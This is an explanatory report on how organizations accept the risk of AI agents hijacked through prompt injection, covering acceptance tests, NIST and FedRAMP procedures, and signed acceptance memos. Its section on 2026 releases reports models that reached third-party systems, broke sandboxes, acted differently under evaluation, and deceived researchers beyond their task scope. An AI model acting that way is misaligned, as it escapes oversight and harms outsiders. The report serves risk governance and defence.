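At the company's illustrative rate of 2%, the answer for small payments depends on which acceptance test it uses. But the measured rates for Claude Fable 5.1 ranged from 0.1% to 12.80%, depending on the evaluation. At 0.1%, neither control is required under any of the acceptance tests, and at 12.80%, both are required under all of them. The company would probably spend its time better attacking its own agent to narrow that range than arguing over whether the right factor is 3 or 10.

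### A fixed ceiling

Some industries limit the probability or size of harm, and operators must stay within the limit whatever the cost. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, operators apply ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), so an industry can combine it with fixed limits.

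The payment company's criterion is a ceiling of this kind: at most a 5% chance of losing more than $25,000 in a year. Without human approval, the agent fails because the chance of at least one $40,000 theft is 64%. With approval and perfect reviewers, each hijack costs $4,000, so losses would exceed $25,000 only after seven hijacks in a year, and the chance of that is below one in 10,000. If reviewers miss 5% of large frauds, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)^50, or 4.9%, and the agent only just passes. If they miss 10%, the chance is 9.5% and the agent fails. To meet its criterion, the company therefore needs reviewers who miss no more than about 5% of large frauds.

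A different ceiling would give a different answer. Suppose the board had written that the agent must not make an unauthorised payment more than once in ten years. Requiring approval for large payments would not help meet that target, because a hijacked agent could still send small ones, and the chance of at least one theft in a year would stay at 64%. The company would have to require approval for every payment or remove the agent's payment tool.

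A company that sets a ceiling also needs good evidence that the system is under it. To show with 95% confidence that an attack success rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 attempts without a single success, and the attempts have to resemble those of real attackers. Testing aviation's limit directly would take three billion flight-hours, so aircraft engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of components and from backups that fail independently. Nobody has comparable failure rates for language models under attack, and the models' layers of defence may not fail independently.

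### Losses that fall on outsiders

The tests so far have counted only the company's own money. Suppose, again for illustration, that each hijack also leaks suppliers' invoices, and that fraudsters use them to take $10,000 from those suppliers. The company could hide most supplier records from the agent for $6,000 a year. This safeguard fails a cost test that counts only the company's losses, because it saves the company nothing, but it passes one that counts everyone's losses, because it saves $10,000 for $6,000.

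A company can miss this difference because of how it defines risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that considers only its own objectives may leave the suppliers' $10,000 out of its calculation.

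A more fundamental objection is that a company may risk what it owns, but has no authority to accept risk for suppliers, who bear part of this loss and had no say in the decision. Counting the loss does not answer this objection, because it applies however small the suppliers' share is and whoever signs.

Taken strictly, the objection rules out too much. An accounts clerk can also fall for a fraudulent email and leak invoices, yet nobody thinks a company needs its suppliers' permission to hire clerks. Ordinary business routinely imposes small risks on others. Defenders can answer that people know roughly how clerks fail, whereas an attack that works on one agent may work against every company that uses the same product. That seems a good reason to set stricter limits on the agent, but not to give each supplier a veto.

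One of the three usual replies from companies is compensation. If the company reimburses every supplier in full, the loss becomes its own expense and is included in the cost test. A cost-benefit test by itself requires only that the gains be large enough to pay the losers, not that anyone actually pay them. Compensation also works badly for harms that money does not repair, such as the exposure of someone's medical history, and it fails if the company goes bankrupt or the victim never learns what happened.

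Disclosing the risk to the people it affects is a weaker response, but it takes little effort. Suppliers who know that an AI agent reads their invoices can confirm any change of bank details by telephone. Disclosure helps only those who can act on it, however, and it does not mean that they have agreed to the risk.

Consent comes closest to meeting the objection. The company could describe the agent in its supplier contracts and let suppliers deal with a person instead. But a small supplier that depends on one large customer can hardly refuse, and it cannot consent for the employees and customers whose details appear on its invoices. Consent also goes out of date when the company changes the model.

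The people affected by an AI system's failure can be hard to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third parties' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but it missed one from January, which it identified in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity and notified all the affected parties. Before it identified the January case, Anthropic could not have warned or compensated the owners of the system involved.

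Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines another case, in which testers had deliberately left internet access on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was measuring the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Internet access was then standard in the institute's cyber tests, a practice it has since ended. The testers and the developer benefited from the realistic test, while outsiders bore some of the risk.

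A company that takes the objection seriously can count outsiders' losses in full, apply a higher disproportion factor to those losses, and limit the harm any one outsider may suffer. The Sizewell factors partly fit this pattern. The inquiry used a lower factor for plant workers, who receive pay and training for the risks they run, than for members of the public who faced a high risk.

### What EU rules require

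Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, to bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to an acceptable level. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then put controls in place for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

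Article 9 does not say how much risk is acceptable. It is stricter about how providers must reduce risk, because the phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost. A strict regulator might call the CaMeL design, which keeps untrusted text away from an agent's planning, feasible because a provider could build it, even though the agent would complete fewer tasks. The provider could reply that a system too limited for its purpose is not a feasible version of that system. Article 9(3) narrows the duty a little by limiting it to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Prompt injection is still covered, because design can reduce the risk even though it cannot remove it.

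The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates. The payment company probably has no duty under the article, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

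A separate EU document covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers that sign it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter concerns "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from such models. Under Commitment 4, a developer decides whether to go ahead in four steps:

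1. It defines measurable tiers for each risk, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and it justifies that method.
3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin, which allows for later improvements in the model, for tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and for safeguards that attackers get around.
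4. It proceeds only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it withholds, restricts or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Developers choose the standard they apply to themselves, so a company under commercial pressure can set its thresholds just above the level its latest model reaches. Step 1 does not prevent this, since a developer whose model reaches the top tier can add another one. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The argument for letting AI developers set their own thresholds is that no regulator yet knows where they belong and the developers hold most of the evidence.

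The Code limits this freedom by requiring disclosure. Developers must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, with a log of what they changed and why. Before a release, they must also report why they judged the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undo that judgement. The payment company could adopt this last requirement. If it uses a factor of 3 to justify refusing to approve small payments, for instance, it can write that the refusal lapses once the attack success rate in tests reaches 3.3%.

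### What researchers have not settled

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and found unsolved problems at every stage. Their main criticism of how developers decide which risks to accept is that they mostly use capability thresholds, as in step 1 of the Code, while other industries use the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold describes what a model could do, but often leaves out who might attack it and how a customer has connected it, which can matter more. For example, a model that is almost harmless when it summarises invoices becomes dangerous if it controls a bank account.

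Developers also apply thresholds differently. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require more safeguards at each successive threshold. Many leave out the safety margin. When two developers find their models acceptable, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether they accepted similar risks.

The choice of baseline can also let risk build up gradually. Many developers judge marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. There is a precedent in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. AI developers, however, compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 even though each one passes. A company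 that renews its acceptance whenever its vendor updates the model can accumulate risk in the same way unless it also sets an absolute limit.

There is also no agreed way to combine different risks. The payment company can add up the risks from its 20 agents because each loss is in dollars. But a frontier model may raise the risks of cyberattacks, discrimination and biological weapons at once, and these have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For severe harms it surely should, because a lower risk of discrimination does not help the victims of a biological attack. It is harder to decide whether a model is acceptable when it has several moderate risks that would each be tolerable alone.

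### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. The company thus judged some risks acceptable with vetted users but not with the general public. It rated the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low" for Mythos 5.2.

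That rating continued one from the summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment was very unlikely. The company still raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. A safety margin ought to work this way, with the rating rising when the company trusts its evidence less. But the higher rating did not stop the later releases, and a word such as "low" cannot be compared with a ceiling like aviation's.

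The new evidence for Mythos 5.2 included tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way outside tests.

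The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. It did so in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's August report had listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can say how wide the safety margin should be.

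In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the "low" rating. He writes that Anthropic's risk assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but he disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold for automated research.

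METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had criticised Anthropic on the same subject a few days earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called an overall speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

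Allowing for error, 1.97 and 2 are the same result. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR accepted the overall judgement of low risk, so the dispute was more about the warning threshold than the danger. But a warning threshold is supposed to trigger precautions early, and it loses most of its value if a developer waits until the evidence is beyond doubt.

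METR had earlier judged a conclusion separately from its support in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that the February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Other readers are less able than METR to check such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic redacted nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it had the right to veto publication. METR worked only from the internal report for that review, whereas its deeper access for the assessment gave it better evidence but let it publish less of that evidence.

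Both large developers also held models back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests it might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release. Withholding a model from customers does not avoid the risk if staff still use it. Anthropic's August report judged catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues found that little is known about how developers decide on internal use.

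OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to The Wall Street Journal's reporting, as relayed by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

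The cancellation is better evidence of a working acceptance criterion than any number of approvals, because OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement. OpenAI clearly accepted some risk, since it had released GPT-6 Astra despite its 4.3% rate of unauthorized transactions in tests. Customers could learn from the cancellation that OpenAI had a limit, but not what rate of unauthorized actions would exceed it, so they still couldn't tell whether an agent built on the next model would stay within its permissions.

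## The signed decision to accept a risk

When OpenAI releases a model, the payment company still has to decide whether to connect that model to its bank account. If nobody decides and the agent runs anyway, the company carries the risk by default. Formal acceptance means a particular person chose to keep the risk, based on evidence others can check.

### What makes an acceptance formal

A formal acceptance has five parts:

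1. It states the risk: what could happen, how often and at what cost.
2. Someone with the authority to commit the organization makes the decision. That person becomes the risk owner, who answers for the risk and for the decision to keep it.
3. It gives evidence of what the organization tried and how well that worked.
4. It sets conditions, such as a payment cap.
5. It has a date, and usually an end date.

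If nobody at the company has heard of prompt injection, the company is in ignorance of the risk and has not accepted it. Tacit toleration is more common in organizations that have a security team. The team raises the problem in a meeting, the attendees move on to another topic, and the agent keeps running. Everyone present knows about the risk, but nobody has decided to accept it, and after a theft each of them can believe that someone else had.

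People often call toleration "risk acceptance" too. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) suggests that smaller organizations with limited staff may rely on risk acceptance more than on active mitigation when geopolitical tensions rise. An organization without the staff to reduce a risk probably also lacks the staff to assess it, so much of this acceptance is presumably toleration.

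A vendor's disclaimer does not mean the customer has accepted the risk. OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved is useful evidence, but OpenAI doesn't know what each customer has connected to its agent. Contract terms that limit the vendor's liability may leave the customer with the loss, but they don't show that anyone at the customer's organization weighed the risk.

If the head of accounts answers a security warning with "noted, go ahead", her email is at best a weak acceptance. It has a name, a date and arguably a decision, but no estimate of the loss and no conditions. If she can only approve spending up to $10,000, she also lacks the authority to accept the risk of a $40,000 theft. A clerk who ticks "I understand that AI can make mistakes" on a set-up screen has not accepted any risk on the company's behalf.

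### The US federal procedure

The US government has an unusually detailed procedure for accepting risks from information systems, and private organizations can adopt it voluntarily. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) gives the decision to an "authorizing official", a senior person who can formally assume responsibility for operating a system. The procedure has five steps:

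1. The system owner assembles an authorization package. It contains an executive summary, plans that describe the controls, assessors' reports on whether those controls work, and a plan of action for correcting weaknesses.
2. The authorizing official, or a designated representative, determines the risk together with the agency's senior security officer. They may question the assessors.
3. The official or representative chooses a response, such as adding a control or accepting a weakness. Assessors retest any control that someone has repaired.
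4. The official consults whoever oversees risk across the whole agency, and then authorizes the system or refuses.
5. The official or representative reports the decision and any serious weaknesses, so that the agency can view its risks together.

The representative may do nearly all of this work but may not make or sign the decision in step 4. Without that rule, a busy official could leave the decision to the representative.

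An authorization comes with terms, an end date and, where useful, a list of events that trigger a review. For example, the official might allow a short live test with few users, extra logging and some functions switched off. If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the official refuses authorization, and a system already running has to stop. The official can withdraw an authorization when the system owner breaks its terms. An agency may drop the end date only if its continuous monitoring is good enough to keep the official informed, and the official must still review the risk at set intervals.

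The plan of action in the package describes how the agency will correct each weakness, but prompt injection is a permanent flaw. A system owner might write "vendor to fix by June", which would make the flaw look temporary. NIST allows a more accurate entry, because the plan can include the reasons for accepting a weakness. After acceptance, the weakness stays in the assessment reports, and the agency monitors it for changes.

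A companion guide, NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk*, explains when acceptance is the right response. Organizations ordinarily accept risks that are within their tolerance. For instance, a data centre in the northeastern United States may accept the risk of earthquakes because major ones are rare there and protection would not be worth its cost. But the guide also allows organizations to accept a substantially greater risk for compelling "mission, business, or operational needs". Its example is an agency that shares very sensitive information with first responders to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

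The exception makes sense for emergencies, but a company should be wary of copying it, because almost any manager can describe a product launch as a compelling business need. A sensible safeguard is to require a more senior signer for any acceptance above the company's limit and to make that acceptance expire soon. In another of the guide's examples, an organization in an emergency accepts an unfiltered connection to an outside provider for a limited time, cuts the connection and then searches for anything harmful that got in.

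Unlike a company's cost test, the federal procedure also requires the authorizing official to judge whether the risk is acceptable for individuals, other organizations and the nation, as well as for the agency. A public official can at least claim to act for the public, but the payment company's finance director has no mandate to act for its suppliers.

### Waivers for high-impact AI

The main federal rules specific to AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are run. The memo applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as access to housing or employment.

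Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for such systems, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring and a chance for people to appeal. They must also complete an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. The person who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign the assessment. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must stop using the AI function, unless it has a waiver or the use is a limited pilot certified by its chief AI officer.

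The memo tells agencies to let trained officials accept AI risks at the "lowest appropriate level". This is compatible with NIST's ban on delegation if the agency head gives the authority to a more junior official, who then signs in person. But that official may be too junior to refuse a project that the agency's leaders want.

Waivers stay at a higher level. Only the agency's chief AI officer may grant one, in coordination with other officials, and cannot delegate that responsibility downwards. The officer must assess the specific system and its context, and then determine in writing that meeting the requirement would do one of two things:

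- increase risks to safety or rights overall; or
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

The officer must recertify each waiver every year, reassess it after significant changes, and report it with the supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary and justification as far as law and policy allow, or state that it has no active waivers.

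A waiver excuses the agency from a requirement, such as testing, but unlike an acceptance, it does not establish that the remaining risk is tolerable. The second ground for a waiver concerns only the agency's operations. An agency that waives testing still needs someone to judge the risk, with less evidence. The memo's wording would even allow a chief AI officer to waive the impact assessment, which contains the signed acceptance.

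Some agencies have set their own rules for waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. By contrast, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its directive, even for prohibited uses. The directive's prohibitions therefore work more like requirements to ask that officer's permission. Wilkinson also reported that the provision had alarmed experts.

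OMB's rules do not require it to publish a government-wide total of waivers, so anyone who wants one has to add up the agencies' own summaries. Even a full count would miss some of the ways agencies avoid the minimum practices. For example, an agency that decides a system is no longer high-impact does not need a waiver for it. The deadline for meeting the practices was 3 April 2026, and FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had complied. Some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified uses of AI or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

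Reclassification can be legitimate, because the definition of high-impact AI depends on how much a decision relies on the AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI tools supporting applicant evaluation probably fall outside the high-impact category, which needs closer risk management (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). The advice suggests that the category still applied that month. M-25-21 replaced an earlier memo, so an agency should check that OMB has not since replaced M-25-21.

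### A memo for the payment agent

The payment company needs something much shorter than a federal package. The test results and names in this version are invented, like the company's other figures.

| Part | Text of the memo | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An email can trick the payment agent into paying a thief. We expect one theft a year, costing $5,800 on average, and a 4.9% chance of losing over $25,000. | Shows the signer a typical year and a bad one |
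| Evidence | In November 2026, 10 of 500 test attacks succeeded, and reviewers missed 5 of 100 dummy frauds. | Lets others check the estimate |
| Alternatives | No model on sale prevents this. Approving small payments too would cost $20,000 a year to save about $4,000. | Explains why the company stopped adding controls |
| Conditions | A person approves payments above $4,000. Software halts the agent once unapproved payments to new accounts total $4,000. | Ties the acceptance to the controls behind the estimate |
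| Changes | If the vendor changes the model, a person approves every payment until we repeat both tests. | Provides a safer way to work while the evidence is out of date |
| Expiry | This acceptance ends on 31 May 2027 or when I leave this post. | Forces a new decision |
| Signature | I accept this risk for the company. Ana Ruiz, finance director, 1 December 2026. | Names the risk owner |

The conditions matter most in daily use. If a manager raises the approval threshold to $10,000 to save reviewers' time, a hijacked agent can steal more before anyone looks, and Ruiz never accepted that larger loss. The expiry line follows the federal procedure, in which a new authorizing official reviews the existing decision and signs a new one if the risk is acceptable. Without that line, Ruiz's successor would inherit a risk they hadn't agreed to.

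The memo covers only the company's own money, so the company would have to deal with any losses to suppliers separately.

### When the signer misunderstands the risk

Ruiz could misjudge the risk even after reading the whole memo, because the estimated 4.9% chance of a large loss is just inside the company's 5% limit and depends on two uncertain rates. At 95% confidence, 10 successes in 500 attacks are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 3.7%, and five missed frauds in 100 with a miss rate of about 1.6% to 11%. If both rates were at the top of their ranges, the chance of losing more than $25,000 would be about 19%. That combination is pessimistic, but a signer should know that the evidence does not rule it out.

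NIST expects authorizing officials to be senior enough to understand the risks they accept, but seniority does not guarantee that they understand language models. Being able to question the assessors directly is more useful. The company could ask Ruiz to describe a bad year in her own words before she signs. If she cannot, the memo should be rewritten or someone else should sign it. The testers should also write the evidence line, because a project team that wants approval may leave out the uncertainty.

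The testers also have to feel free to report bad results. NIST observes that staff tend to be more open in organizations that don't punish people for sharing adverse information.

### When the signer gains from the deployment

Suppose the head of accounts gets a $10,000 bonus if the agent goes live, while the company bears any loss from theft. She gains from signing whether the expected loss is $5,800 a year or the $37,000 implied by the 12.80% success rate in the adaptive test of Fable 5.1. Her signature is therefore weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

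The federal procedure has this problem too. Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or run the operations it supports, so they often want it to go ahead. They also determine how independent the assessors must be. NIST tells organizations to avoid conflicts of interest when one person fills several risk management roles, but an official with only one role can still have a stake in the result.

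There is a good argument for having the person who runs the operation sign anyway. A security chief who is blamed for thefts but gets no credit for savings has reason to refuse almost everything. The person who runs the operation has reason to weigh both, provided that the losses affect her too. NIST notes that leaders set an organization's risk tolerance partly through what they reward and penalise, so a bonus for launching the agent can undo a cautious written policy.

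The payment company could charge any theft to the budget of the department that benefits from the agent, and have someone outside that department choose the testers. It could also use joint authorization, in which two or more officials, such as the finance director and the security chief, share responsibility for the decision. This makes it harder for one person to decide based on their own bonus, but each signer may assume that the other has checked the evidence. Charging the losses to the department that benefits seems the better first step because it changes what the signer wants.

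### When the vendor changes the model

Ruiz accepts the risk of an agent that her company's testers attacked in November. If the vendor replaces the model in January, the November test results will describe a system the company no longer uses.

Federal agencies face a similar problem with shared services. An agency may issue an "authorization to use" for a system that another federal body has already authorized. The agency reviews the existing package, considers how old the results are and whether its own environment differs, and accepts the risk to its own information. It may ask for more controls or add its own. NIST makes the customer agency responsible for ensuring that the provider reports significant changes, and suggests requiring this in a contract or other agreement. It warns that changes by outside providers can be hard to detect.

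A company that rents a commercial model usually has less information for this decision. Its closest equivalent to an authorization package may be the system card, which the vendor writes about its own product without knowing how the customer will connect it to other systems. The acceptance should also cover the whole service, including any fallback model, such as the one behind Fable 5.1.

Under the federal procedure, a change is significant if it is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. An upgrade does not automatically qualify. A customer can rarely judge this from a vendor's announcement, so the payment company should treat every model change as significant until its own tests suggest otherwise.

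Those tests can be fairly simple. Suppose the company runs 500 attacks against the new model and withholds approval if 16 or more succeed. If the true success rate is still 2%, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the rule detects the increase about 85% of the time. The company should include new attacks as well as old ones.

During a retest, a person approves every payment. Having a person approve small payments costs $20,000 a year, so a two-week retest adds about $800. That cost is low enough that the company doesn't need to avoid upgrades, which often make an agent harder to hijack. This process fails only if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone. The company should ask for notice of changes in its contract, and run a small set of attacks every week in case the vendor doesn't give it.

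### How many organizations check before deployment

In its annual cybersecurity survey, the World Economic Forum asked respondents whether their organizations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deployment. In the 2026 edition, 64% said yes, up from 37% in 2025. The 64% consisted of 40% whose organizations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% whose organizations assessed them only once. Respondents included chief executives and chief information security officers, and their organizations ranged from 1,000 or fewer employees to more than 100,000.

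The rise is large, but an organization could answer yes if it had a process, even one that half its departments ignored. The World Economic Forum therefore claims more than the question supports when it describes the 64% as organizations "assessing" their tools. The question was also about security, so a company that never checked how often its agent invents invoice numbers could still answer yes. The question did not cover whether anyone signed for the remaining risk, and the share of organizations with a formal acceptance is probably well below 64%.

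In the same survey, 87% of respondents said that AI-related vulnerabilities had grown as a risk during 2025. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23% saw the risk growing while their organization had no process for checking AI tools before deploying them. Most of those organizations that use AI tools are probably tolerating the risk tacitly.

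## Exception registers and expiry dates

An exception register lists in one place the risks an organization has accepted and the requirements it has not met, with an owner, a reason and a review date for each. Without one, Ana Ruiz may have forgotten by the spring about the memo she signed for the payment agent, and her successor may never find it. Companies often confuse the register with other records.

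| Record | What it lists | When an entry comes off |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Every significant risk, decided or not | The risk disappears |
| Vulnerability backlog | Flaws waiting for a fix | Someone fixes the flaw |
| Remediation plan | Promised fixes, with dates | The team finishes the work |
| Exception register | Accepted risks and unmet requirements | The company meets the requirement or stops the activity |

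Prompt injection belongs in the first and last of these. In a backlog, it would sit near the bottom for years until engineers stopped noticing it, and listing it in a remediation plan would make it look temporary.

US agencies call their remediation plan a "plan of action and milestones", and accepted flaws often end up in it. The consultancy InfusionPoints (2026) reads this year's federal cloud rules as clarifying that the plan is not a catch-all for accepted flaws. But the same rules suggest that an agency update its plan when it keeps using a cloud service whose accepted flaws put the agency's own systems at risk.

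### The payment agent's entry

The memo contains the argument for accepting the risk. The register entry needs only enough information for someone to find the decision, check that it is still valid, and add it to the others.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Number | EX-014 |
| Unmet requirement | No outside text causes a payment that nobody authorised |
| Reason | No model on sale reliably separates instructions from data |
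| Remaining risk | $5,800 a year expected; 4.9% chance of losing over $25,000 |
| Controls relied on | Human approval above $4,000; $4,000 cap on unapproved payments to new accounts |
| Risk owner | Ana Ruiz, finance director |
| Accepted and ends | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027 |
| Early review | New tool, new data, model change, incident or worse test result |
| Shared parts | Same model and payment login as 19 other agents |
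| Prediction | No more than two thefts before the end date |

The company can use the prediction to find out whether its estimate was wrong. If the agent faces 25 attacks in six months and each has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of three or more thefts is 1.3%. A third theft would be strong evidence that attacks are more frequent or more successful than Ruiz believed when she signed.

### FedRAMP's accepted vulnerabilities

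FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has some of the most detailed rules on flaws that remain unfixed. It launched a new version in June 2026. The vulnerability rules in that version become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

In its definitions, FedRAMP (2026) separates several conditions that companies tend to run together:

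- A *remediated* vulnerability is gone.
- A *fully mitigated* one still exists, but its likelihood or impact is negligible.
- A *partially mitigated* one is less dangerous than before but still a real risk.
- An *overdue* one is late, though the provider intends to deal with it.
- An *accepted* one is a vulnerability that the provider does not intend to remediate or fully mitigate, or will not within the maximum period.

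FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a provider to classify a flaw as accepted if it has not fully mitigated or remediated the flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or will not do so. Without this rule, a provider could describe the same flaw as nearly fixed for years. But a flaw can also become "accepted" because time ran out, without anyone having weighed it, so FedRAMP's term is broader than formal acceptance.

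FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends interim deadlines for reducing a flaw's impact, based on how bad exploitation would be, how likely it is, and whether an attack can arrive from the internet. The deadlines range from 12 hours for the worst flaws at the highest level of certification to 192 days for the mildest. If a full fix is impossible, the provider should keep reducing the risk even after accepting it.

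Providers must report at least monthly to the agencies that use the service. For each accepted vulnerability, they give eight items:

1. a tracking number;
2. when and how they detected it;
3. when they finished evaluating it;
4. whether an attack can reach it from the internet;
5. whether exploitation is likely;
6. the current impact rating, from 1 to 5;
7. why they accepted it; and
8. anything else that would help agencies judge or reduce the risk.

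The list includes neither a named risk owner nor an end date. Providers must report both current and past impact ratings for other vulnerabilities, but only the current rating for accepted ones. This seems a mistake, because a rating that has gradually risen is one of the best signs that a provider should reconsider accepting the vulnerability. An agency can still reconstruct the history by keeping the old monthly reports. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers must also list accepted vulnerabilities in a quarterly report.

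Prompt injection appears to fall within FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability, which covers any attribute of a system that could help defeat its security controls. It would also usually count as internet-reachable. FedRAMP's example is SQL injection, where an attacker's text reaches a database that may have no internet connection. An attacker's text can likewise reach an agent through the email it reads.

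FedRAMP says a flaw no longer counts as internet-reachable once the provider blocks dangerous input from reaching it. That works for attacks a filter can reliably recognise, but a provider that applied it to prompt injection because it had bought a filter would understate the risk. Calling a flaw "fully mitigated" can also understate the risk, because a success rate that looks negligible on a fixed benchmark can be far higher against an adaptive attacker.

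### Vendors' lists of known issues

Some vendors publish part of their list of known risks. In November 2025, Google's public "known issues" page for Antigravity, its AI coding tool, included two prompt injection attacks through the tool's browser agent, one to steal data and the other to run code, according to a finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (Willison, 2025). Google said it was working on fixes but would not pay researchers who reported those problems again. Google (2023) had already ruled out rewards for known issues when it set the terms for reporting flaws in its AI products.

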